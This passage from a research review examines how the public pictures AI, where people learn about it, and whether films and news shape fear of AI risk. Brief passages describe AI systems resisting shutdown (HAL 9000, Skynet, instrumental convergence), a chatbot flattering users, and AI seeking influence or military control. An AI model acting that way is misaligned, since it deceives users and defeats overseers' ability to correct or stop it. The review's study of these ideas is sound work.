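Participants also blamed people in every scenario. Some blamed the programmers, whom they saw as the cause of anything the technology does. Others blamed the user for writing a poor prompt, being gullible or not walking away. Earlier, in the general part of the interviews, 17 participants had mentioned people misusing AI, and one called this "a people problem". Participants blamed people least for the illogical writing advice, which some attributed to a fault or a hacker.

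These numbers come from so few participants that they are weak evidence about the wider public. Conservatives were less willing to take part, and Banks analysed the interviews alone. Each scenario was also designed to violate a particular moral value, such as fairness or loyalty, rather than to test whether people can tell misalignment from malfunction.

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's "folk theories" (roughly, mental models) of chatbots. The theories covered how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. People formed them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

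All of these methods can mislead people. The term "machine learning" might suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation. As Lin explains, the numbers in the model stay fixed while people use it, and anything it recalls from earlier chats comes from records that the product stores separately and adds to the text. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine is also wrong but works well enough in practice. Li and colleagues found that people's theories shape how they use chatbots, and someone who treats one as a search engine types questions and mostly gets good answers. This may be why regular users did no better in Searchlight's survey.

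### Five lay models of AI

Five mental models of AI recur in these studies: a database, an obedient tool, a faulty product, a humanlike mind and an instrument of its owners. This grouping is a synthesis of the studies, none of which sorted people this way, so nobody knows how many people hold each model. The table applies each model to a chatbot that calls a weak business plan brilliant.

| Mental model | Why the chatbot praises the plan | What would fix it |
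|---|---|---|
| Database | It found a wrong assessment in its data | Correct the data |
| Obedient tool | The user asked for praise, or asked badly | Teach people to write better prompts |
| Faulty product | It has a defect | Repair it or switch to another chatbot |
| Humanlike mind | It wants the user to like it | Teach it to be honest |
| Instrument of its owners | The company earns more when users come back | Regulate the company |

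One of Banks's participants described a language model as "just a huge repository of data". People who picture AI as a database will worry about false, outdated or biased information and about who can see their private data. They will want better sources, corrections and links, and they have little reason to fear that AI will act on its own.

Some people see AI as an obedient tool that is dangerous only in the wrong hands. On this view, the remedies are to punish criminals, restrict access and teach everyone else to use AI properly. In the Wisconsin survey, 42 percent agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33 percent disagreed. This belief may help to explain why more Americans fear people who use AI than AI that acts on its own. But the survey statement is ambiguous. One could say that a flattering chatbot does what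 humans told it to do, since humans chose to reward it for high ratings.

For people who see AI that behaves badly as a faulty product, the danger depends on how much others rely on it. A chatbot that gets a recipe wrong is a nuisance, but one that gets a dose of medicine wrong could kill. People with this view will look to testing, repairs and compensation as remedies. Lin describes such a case, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible. People who think this way may expect AI to become safer as it becomes more capable, because it will make fewer mistakes. That is reasonable for malfunctions, but a more capable system could also be better at pursuing the wrong goal.

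People who imagine AI as having a humanlike mind can easily picture it having goals of its own. They will fear motives such as resentment or ambition, and will want to teach the AI good values, confine it or avoid building a conscious machine at all. They may overlook the risk from a system that shows no sign of feeling anything. In *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico (2025) interviewed 20 people about pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The participants explained the pictures partly by attributing "mental states" to the model.

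This way of talking about AI seems to have become more common. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, including a tool, a library, a brain, a friend, a thief and a god. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the metaphors became 34 percent more humanlike, based on a language model's estimates of whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". This method measures people's wording more than their beliefs, because someone can call AI a friend without thinking it has feelings.

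People who see AI as an instrument of its owners think the danger comes from companies and governments. They expect surveillance, political bias and lost jobs, and they will want regulation or a change in who controls AI. One person told Civiqs that AI itself wasn't frightening, but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) found similar thinking in interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, whose ethical concerns centred on AI as something people make and use. Owners can shape a model for their own ends. Lin describes how the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refuses political questions or repeats the party line, partly because of its training and partly because of filters in the official app. But this view assumes that owners get the behaviour they want, which isn't true when an AI is misaligned.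 It could explain why a company would launch a chatbot too early, but not why the chatbot then behaved in ways the company didn't expect.

Many people probably use more than one of these models. In the Wisconsin survey, 65 percent agreed that generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions", and 42 percent agreed that it can only do what humans tell it to do, so at least 7 percent agreed with both. Some of those who said AI should be held responsible may have been thinking of the company. One of Banks's participants combined two models more openly, saying that an AI was "looking out for its best interests" and that these would come from whoever had programmed it.

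Which model people use may also depend on how familiar they are with AI. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Amon Rapp, Chiara Di Lodovico and Luigi Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. People who knew computer science or used chatbots heavily saw it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and they became more afraid of AI in general. So a chatbot's mistake could lead someone to fear autonomous AI even if they had never seen a film or read a news story about it.

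## Where do people say they learn about AI?

In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults where they got information about AI. The top sources were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. The firm conducted the poll for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict limits on the most advanced AI. Surveys by organisations without that interest also put news and social media near the top, but the order depends on the question.

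### The Future of Life Institute survey

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorts respondents into three groups by how well they knew what AI could already do. Respondents said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within some number of years, or would never gain it. The firm grouped them by their number of correct answers.

| | High (12–16 correct) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
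|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Top information sources | Science communicators, traditional news | Social media, traditional news | Social media, traditional news |
| Age and education | 47% aged 55 or over, 53% with a degree | Close to average | 36% aged 18–34, 78% without a degree |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
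| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |

The high scorers were also older and better educated, and either difference could affect both what people know and where they look for information. People who already know a lot about AI may also seek out science communicators. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that science communicators inform people and social media doesn't.

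Most people knew that AI can recommend films and translate text, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Fewer than half were right about its ability to deceive people or resist being shut down. These two abilities matter most for misalignment, so even people who know what AI is useful for may not know how it can misbehave.

Part of the link between knowledge and concern may come from how the firm measured knowledge. Someone who already fears AI is likely to say that it can deceive people and resist shutdown, and will be marked right even without having read about any experiments. Someone who thinks that deception requires intention, and that chatbots have none, will lose a point for defining the word differently. This probably doesn't explain much of the link, since most of the 16 abilities would need to have this problem to explain the whole gap. Low scorers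 were also less enthusiastic about nearly all the benefits, which suggests that many of them were unsure what to think.

Asking people how much they know would not have been a good substitute. Respondents who called their own knowledge advanced or expert had views closer to the low scorers' views, and 46 percent supported unrestricted AI development. All three groups used AI about equally often, although more of the low scorers had never tried it.

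### How the sponsor and the descriptions could affect the answers

A sponsor can influence a survey through the questions it asks and the results it puts first. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that 64 percent thought companies should never build superhuman AI, or should build it only after it is proven safe and controllable. Only 30 percent chose "never", so more than half of the 64 percent would accept the technology under some conditions. Half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies built it without proper safeguards. People who expect good safeguards could agree with that without being worried.

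The institute's interest is a stronger reason to doubt the knowledge score than to doubt the ranking of sources. The institute has less to gain from whether people name television or social media, and for the knowledge score someone had to decide which abilities to include and which answers to count as correct.

Before answering the questions about benefits and risks, respondents read a description of "expert-level AI". It began with "autonomous AI systems that can independently pursue complex goals" and listed tasks such as running a company's strategy and writing software for critical infrastructure. A second description covered "superhuman AI", which would outperform the best humans at almost every mental task. According to this description, many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. Both descriptions noted that supporters expect benefits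 and critics warn of risks.

Without a description of AI, respondents would have been answering about different things. But the survey's description gave people who had pictured AI as a database a picture of an independent agent. In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened. The answers about risk therefore show what people think after reading about such systems, and may not show what they believed beforehand. Respondents didn't accept everything they read, however. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had read that many researchers consider this possible.

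In Bryson Gillette's results, the questions about current abilities, AI use and general concern appear before the descriptions of superhuman AI, and the question about information sources appears last. If the interviews followed the same order, the descriptions can't have affected answers to the earlier questions, but they could have affected the answers about sources. They probably didn't stop people from mentioning the news, but they might have led people to think of where they heard about dangerous AI and leave out where they learned to use a chatbot.

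Other surveys describe AI too, usually in milder terms. Pew Research Center (2025) used one sentence, saying that AI is designed to learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Eileen Yam, a research director at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew takes care to ask the public about high-level attitudes and often lets people answer "not sure". Around a fifth do on some questions. This approach avoids long descriptions, but Pew learns less about what people think of systems that don't exist yet.

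Even a mild description in a survey can suggest an answer. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, Eom and colleagues told respondents that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision". Before asking about generative AI, they called it "a tool", which may have encouraged some of the 42 percent who then agreed that such systems can only do what humans tell them to do.

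### What other surveys find

The closest comparisons come from surveys about news, politics and science in general. Social media was Americans' most common source of news in a May 2026 Gallup poll, according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). This matches the Future of Life Institute's result.

The order changes when people name their main source. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* reports a March 2026 survey in which 37 percent of adults relied mainly on news media for information about the healthcare system, and only 13 percent on social media. The figures for voting and elections were almost the same. When Pew asked in December 2025 where people go first to learn more about breaking news, 36 percent chose a news organisation they preferred, 28 percent a search engine and 19 percent social media.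 Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, also found that traditional media were the leading source of political information, with social media growing.

These results are compatible. Someone may see social media posts about AI every day without looking for them, and turn to a newspaper when a subject seems important. They would then hear about AI most often on social media but rely on the newspaper. It isn't obvious which influences their beliefs more.

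Between November 2025 and March 2026, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked 30,698 people aged 16 or over how they prefer to hear about developments in science and health (DSIT, 2026). Respondents could choose up to three options. Television or radio news was the most common choice, at 59 percent. Newspapers and magazines were chosen by 36 percent, as were social media posts, while 33 percent chose documentaries, 16 percent chose friends, family or colleagues, and 15 percent chose podcasts.

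Britons may hear about AI differently from how they hear about medicine, and people don't always get information from the sources they prefer. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that social media is the top source everywhere. Television and radio news ranked above social media only among people aged 35 or over.

### Chatbots as a source

A chatbot's answers and behavior can both affect what people believe about AI. One person might ask a chatbot whether AI could escape human control and accept the answer. Another might see a chatbot make up a court case and decide that AI is too incompetent to be dangerous. Neither is likely to think of this as following the news.

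Many Americans now have such experiences. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, 24 percent of them daily. Forty-two percent of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 13 percent used them to get news. In the Gallup poll, 7 percent relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, and 57 percent didn't use them for news at all. For breaking news, 1 percent of Pew's respondents went to a chatbot first. So people use chatbots much more to look things up than to get news, but these figures don't show how often they ask chatbots about AI itself.

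People don't necessarily believe AI's answers. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21 percent of Americans thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), based on a survey in six countries, found that many people check AI answers in search results, especially on health and politics. Answers about the future of AI are harder to check because they can't be looked up in a reference book.

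A chatbot also may not be the original source of what it tells people. Its answer may repeat a news article, a company's safety policy or an idea from a novel in its training text, but the user will remember the chatbot as the source.

### Why daily users and non-users disagree

Two American surveys found that people who use AI often are much more optimistic about it than people who don't. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked whether AI would make society better or worse over the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) asked about AI's impact on the country over ten years, and let people answer that the good and the bad would be equal.

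| Survey | Group | Expect a good effect | Expect a bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC, November 2025 | Daily personal users | 66% | 31% |
| NORC, November 2025 | People who never use AI personally | 19% | 65% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Heavy users | 29% | 29% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | No use in the past month | 9% | 54% |

NORC also found that 80 percent of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20 percent of people who never used it. Its report concludes that familiarity "appears to build confidence". The difference could also arise because people who already trusted AI were more likely to use it.

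There is good evidence that suspicion keeps people from using AI. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* found in December 2025 that the share of people who cited lack of trust as a reason for not using AI had doubled in a year. Among British non-users who answered DSIT's survey online, 44 percent preferred to do things without AI, 33 percent were worried about privacy or security, and 31 percent were worried about its accuracy.

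Other differences between users and nonusers, such as education, could also help explain why users are more optimistic about AI. In NORC's survey, 78 percent of graduates used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50 percent of people with no more than a high school education, and graduates also trusted it more. Users' youth can't explain their optimism, because Pew found that younger Americans were more likely to use ChatGPT but also more likely to expect AI to harm society.

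Americans did not become more confident in AI as more of them used it, which suggests that use alone does not build confidence. Rutgers University found that the share who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 percent in late 2024 to 72 percent in summer 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent. Republicans replaced Democrats as the more confident party, by 56 to 44 percent, which politics explains more easily than chatbot use does. Use could still have raised confidence while bad news lowered it.

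Following the same people over time is a better test. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both early and mid-2026, but its report doesn't compare those who started using AI between the interviews with those who didn't. Its group averages can mislead because people can move between groups. Between the two surveys, the share of heavy users who expected a good effect rose from 23 to 29 percent, and the share of non-users who expected a bad one rose from 46 to 54 percent. Non-users also grew from 16 to 21 percent of adults. If some disappointed users stopped using AI, both changes in opinion could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The groups were also small enough for chance to have played a part.

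These questions all measure attitudes. A daily user who expects AI to improve society may still picture it as a database, an obedient tool or a humanlike mind.

### What people don't notice or remember

Even honest survey respondents can report only what they noticed. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 60 percent of Americans said they read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, 30 percent said they didn't, and 10 percent weren't sure. Those who weren't sure may have read dozens of these summaries without realizing what they were.

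Browsing records avoid this problem. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed one month of people's web visits and found that about six in ten people had opened a search page with an AI-generated summary. Visits to more in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. Much of what people see about AI online therefore seems to be brief, such as a headline or a sentence in an article about something else, and they are unlikely to remember it when a pollster calls. But browsing records can't show what someone saw on television or heard from a friend, or whether they read a page they opened.

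People also hear a great deal about AI, and nobody keeps a record of where each idea came from. In a survey of 2,036 people, Fathom (2025) found that by late summer 2025 Americans were seeing, reading or hearing more about AI than about the cost of healthcare. Suppose a woman saw a film about a murderous computer when she was twelve. Thirty years later, she reads an article about AI escaping human control and finds it convincing, partly because the idea is already familiar. If a pollster asks where she learned about the danger, she will name the article.

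People asked where they learn about AI might leave out a thriller they remember, because few people think of a thriller as a source of information. They mention fiction more readily when the question is about fear, as in the answers about autonomous AI that Civiqs collected.

"Social media" is an incomplete answer for a different reason. People who give it are reporting where they saw an idea, but not its source. The post could have been a news report, a film clip, an advertisement from an AI company or a campaigner's warning.

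## How much comes from films and other fiction?

In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer network built for the American military becomes intelligent and tries to exterminate humanity. Many people use fiction like this to picture an AI disaster, but there is little evidence that those who watch more of it are more afraid of AI. The research therefore doesn't fully support the common claim that such films taught the public to fear AI.

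Some AI researchers blame films for how the public sees their work. In interviews for *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, nine of ten British researchers and four of eight Canadian ones discussed exaggerated portrayals of AI, and one researcher complained of reporting that treats AI as if it were "from the films". Members of the public in the focus groups for *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* also thought that popular culture could leave people frightened or confused. One participant recalled first hearing of AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, but saw it as part of "a fantasy world".

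The claim also has political uses. In Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe how campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and how the weapons' supporters accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people.

### What comes to mind first

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults an open-ended question about which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29 percent named chatbots, 7 percent named images and videos, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

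At most 8 percent thought of a film, because that category also includes robots. But respondents were asked for a technology, which may have discouraged them from naming films. A first association also shows only what is easiest to recall. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day will probably think of it first, and may still think of *The Terminator* when a pollster asks about human extinction. People can also think of a film without believing it. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) quotes a student who first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but decided on reflection that things would not turn out that way.

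Two surveys from early 2020, before chatbots became popular, allow a rough comparison. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 people in the United States to describe AI in one word.

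| Survey | What people had to name | Robots | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues, March 2020 | First thing that comes to mind | 29% | 11% |
| Nader and colleagues, spring 2020 | One word for AI | 37% | Part of an 11% group who named future technology |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | First technology that comes to mind | 8% for both together | 8% for both together |

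The wording differs too much to measure the decline exactly, but people clearly associated AI with robots more often before they had chatbots to think of. Even in 2020, only 35 of Brewer and colleagues' 1,936 respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, the military network in the film.

In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, far more Americans named AI as a possible cause of human extinction in 2026 than in 2022. *The Terminator* was already 38 years old in 2022, so it can't explain the rise by itself, though it may have made later warnings easier to believe. The age pattern also doesn't fit well with the idea that the films caused the fear. In YouGov's 2023 poll, adults under 30, who were born after the first two *Terminator* films came out, were more worried than the over-65s, though they may have seen those films later or grown up with others.

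### Asking people whether films influenced them

For *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), Negi, Negi and colleagues surveyed 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India in March 2025, and 67.5 percent agreed that science fiction films had influenced their views on AI. The abstract calls films "a primary influence", but the students did not rate the influence of news, teachers or chatbots, so the survey can't show that films mattered more than other sources.

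The students' viewing habits are another reason to doubt the influence they reported. About half (51 percent) watched science fiction films no more than twice a year, and some of those never watched any. At least 18 percent of all students must therefore have agreed that the films had influenced them despite watching so few. These students may have watched more when they were younger, but people also tend to agree with survey statements, especially when the whole survey is about films and AI.

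Even a truthful "yes" doesn't show what the influence was. On a five-point scale, the students' average concern about AI surpassing human control was only 2.82. They agreed more that science fiction helps people understand and adopt AI (3.62) than that it creates fear (2.64). Negi and colleagues had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the students would have thought without the films.

People can also fail to notice that fiction has influenced them. Of the 60 students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in Budapest, eight said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up without being asked. Mentioning a film doesn't prove that it changed someone's mind, but people who use films to explain their views may not be good judges of whether films affected those views.

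### Do people who watch more science fiction fear AI more?

A better method is to ask about viewing and beliefs separately and compare the answers. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 19 percent of respondents thought that AI could take over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than other people. Their odds of believing that AI could replace human jobs were 1.39 times as high, but the figure was similar for people who got their information from the news (1.45).

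Whether people found the stories realistic may have mattered a little more. Among those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically, 24 percent believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of those who disagreed. Nader and colleagues call the relationship statistically significant, but the two groups contained only 455 and 175 people, and chance could explain a five-point gap. The belief may also come first, since someone who already thinks AI could take over is more likely to find *The Terminator* realistic.

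The people who found such stories realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, and their odds of saying they could feel affection for an AI were four times as high. The friendly robots in fiction may help explain this. When respondents chose the images they associated with AI in entertainment, 647 picked helpful robots and 527 picked killer robots.

Before the survey, Nader and colleagues held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. The participants talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. Only one considered a doomsday scenario realistic. This person expected a very intelligent AI to destroy the world by accident while "trying to optimize some product", which is much closer to misalignment than to the film's plot.

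In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, even though the popular series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds being imprisoned and tortured. Here too, people who like new technology may simply choose to watch more stories about it.

Brewer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by following the same people over time. They interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020, about six months after the first survey, and tested whether watching science fiction predicted a change in support for AI. On a five-point scale, support rose only about 0.06 points more among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among those who rarely watched it, a difference well within the range of chance. For technology news, the difference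 was 0.30 points. Science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other habits. Watching it tended to go with falling support among people who often discussed technology, and with rising support among those who followed technology news. But all such combinations together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in later attitudes.

Six months is a short time to look for an effect that may have begun in childhood. Brewer and colleagues also measured support for AI rather than how people picture the danger, though they did ask what came to mind about AI. Frequent viewers were no more likely than others to mention catastrophes or technology out of control.

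A more basic difficulty is that people can know a film's plot without watching it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one of the Budapest students said. Another had picked up the idea of an AI takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet. If nearly everyone knows stories about murderous machines, people who watch a lot of science fiction and people who watch none may hold the same beliefs, even if those beliefs came from films. So these surveys are evidence against the idea that more viewing causes more fear, but they can't show what people would believe if nobody had made such films.

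### What happens in experiments

Young and Carpenter tested the "killer robots" label in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents said which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and gave their opinion of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of science fiction before they thought about the weapons.

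Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most dedicated fans of science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and they were more opposed still if they had been reminded of the films. Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen, so the fans may have differed from everyone else in other ways. An effect in one small group also deserves some suspicion when the experiment finds no overall effect, because chance produces such results fairly often.

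In an earlier poll, Carpenter also found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change how many people supported the idea of a campaign for a ban. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". However, people can oppose autonomous weapons because they fear how armies will use them, without expecting the weapons to turn on their owners. These results are therefore better evidence of fear of misuse than of fear of misalignment.

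Pictures from films may have more effect when they match the text beside them. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw pictures of either menacing characters, such as Skynet, or friendly robots, with text that presented AI as either social progress or a danger out of control. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the menacing pictures with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw the friendly robots with the text about progress.

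In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, or one about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel a stronger personal connection to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. These results held two weeks later.

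That is good evidence that one film can change how people understand a machine, and that the change can last longer than an afternoon. It is weaker evidence about what people will do, because the experiment randomized only which film people watched, not the later steps from understanding to willingness. The robot was also friendly. A direct test of the claim about *The Terminator* would show people a whole film about hostile AI and then ask them how they think AI could go wrong, and none of these experiments did that.

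*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, though not specifically on AI. The stories made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics.

### What fiction helps people imagine

Most of this research is about whether fiction makes people like or fear AI, but Vicsek and Pinter studied what it allows people to imagine. They interviewed 30 Budapest undergraduates in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction. The students first described the best and worst futures they could imagine with AI and robots, however unlikely, and said separately what they expected to happen.

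Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. They did so especially often when describing their worst futures, and about a third gave a title instead of a description. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" They found good futures harder to describe. They talked, usually briefly, about better healthcare or robots that did the washing-up, and only a few took examples from fiction.

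The students' expectations were different. Most thought that films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided.

This fits the Civiqs responses, in which people who feared autonomous AI often mentioned science fiction. People seem to draw on films when describing an AI catastrophe, much as they might mention *Jaws* when talking about sharks. But Vicsek and Pinter's sample was small, young and educated, and asking students about a terrible future with robots may itself have made them think of films.

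The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some concluded from using a chatbot that the films were exaggerated. Others thought the films might be right, since AI could already hold a conversation.

Scholars have disagreed about whether films directly mislead the public. Vicsek and Pinter cite Kitzinger's research on biotechnology in Britain, which found that most people did not treat science fiction as a forecast. The Budapest interviews suggest that people can reject a film as a forecast and still have no other detailed picture of what could go wrong with AI.

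### How three plots compare with alignment research

Many of these stories contain a real idea from alignment research. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI risk to newcomers, starts with older tales such as that of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and then can't eat. He gets exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted. The flattering version of ChatGPT went wrong in a similar way.

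But Midas states his wish in words and gets exactly what he asked for. A model learns from scores instead, so it could understand what its engineers meant and still do whatever scored well. AISafety.info notes that people in the field disagree about whether language models' apparent understanding of human intentions makes such failures less likely. Midas also discovers his mistake when he tries to eat, whereas OpenAI's early testers seemed to like the model's flattery.

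In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew after they discuss shutting it down, which it regards as a threat to the mission. Alignment researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence, which means that systems with very different goals may have reason to take the same steps. A system can't fly to Jupiter or make paper clips if it is switched off, so resisting shutdown would help with either task, even if the system doesn't hate anyone or fear death. The film departs from this idea by giving HAL a voice and a personality, which makes it easy to see it as a frightened or jealous crew member.

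Skynet's motives are similar. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a line of dialogue in the first *Terminator* film says Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators try to shut it down and it fights back. AISafety.info adds that competition, much like an arms race between AI developers, makes Skynet's rise hard to avoid.

The rest is less like alignment research. The films involve time travel and humanlike killing machines, and the two sides in their war are fairly evenly matched, while many researchers worry about an AI far more capable than its opponents. The second film also ties the disaster to Skynet becoming self-aware, though the flattering chatbot didn't need self-awareness to go wrong.

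### Should advocates disown *The Terminator*?

People who warn about AI disagree about whether to use this comparison, and many reject it. skluug quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk because people who picture robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" will find the subject ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious AI a "cartoon fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of alignment research, complained in the same conversation about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

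skluug thinks that this is a mistake. The argument for worrying about AI has two parts, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals, and *The Terminator* contains both. An advocate who says the danger is nothing like the film, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will confuse listeners or seem evasive. There may also be a missed opportunity. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* appeared around the time that protection against asteroids was gaining political support. But Ord also mentions a comet that had recently struck Jupiter, so the films may not deserve much of the credit, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

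The two sides are partly talking about different things. skluug is right that Skynet acts in self-defence, but AISafety.info says popular culture remembers it as malicious. An advocate who mentions the film can't choose which version the audience has in mind.

Some of the dispute concerns what an AI disaster would look like. In an article that skluug criticises, the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that such a disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*. Matthews drew on scenarios by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, including one in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took influence to mean persuading people, but Christiano later explained that it included control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

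Neither side has measured how the comparison affects audiences. Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests that both may overestimate the effect, since calling weapons "killer robots" neither frightened most people nor put them off. The Budapest interviews give more support to those who want to avoid the film. Students who recognised a danger from science fiction often placed it a century or two in the future, and Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble a film plot. Mentioning *The Terminator* might embarrass listeners who already fear sounding silly, as Elsey and Moss suspected some Britons do, or it might show them that they can talk about their worry.

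AISafety.info advises using such stories as illustrations and never as arguments. It also points out that some dangerous kinds of misalignment would make dull films, so people are less likely to have seen them on screen.

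## What does news coverage teach people about AI risk?

News stories about harm from AI are mostly about jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination. Extinction and loss of control appeared in a small minority of these stories up to late 2024. In experiments, headlines about catastrophe make readers slightly more likely to think AI could cause one. But researchers who followed Dutch adults through 2023 found no sign that the tone of people's usual news sources changed their opinion of ChatGPT.

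### What the stories are about

The broadest analysis is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected English-language online articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, mostly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify which of 42,853 articles reported at least one harm, and to sort the harms in those 16,312 articles into categories. The shares below add up to more than 100 percent because one article could report several kinds of harm.

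| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misalignment | 7.2% |
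| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles that reported harm and just under 3 percent of all the AI articles. Economic risks, one part of the societal category, appeared more than three times as often.

These figures are approximate. When two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand to check GPT-4o's work, they found that it had put about 15 percent of them in a plainly wrong category. Errors on that scale could change the figure for existential risk considerably, but they are unlikely to bring it near 50 percent. Allaham and colleagues also dropped six of their twelve categories because the model was too unreliable on them. One of the six covered poor performance and safety failures, so the study doesn't measure how often people read that AI makes mistakes. The sample also leans towards free news sites because the researchers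 couldn't get past many paywalls.

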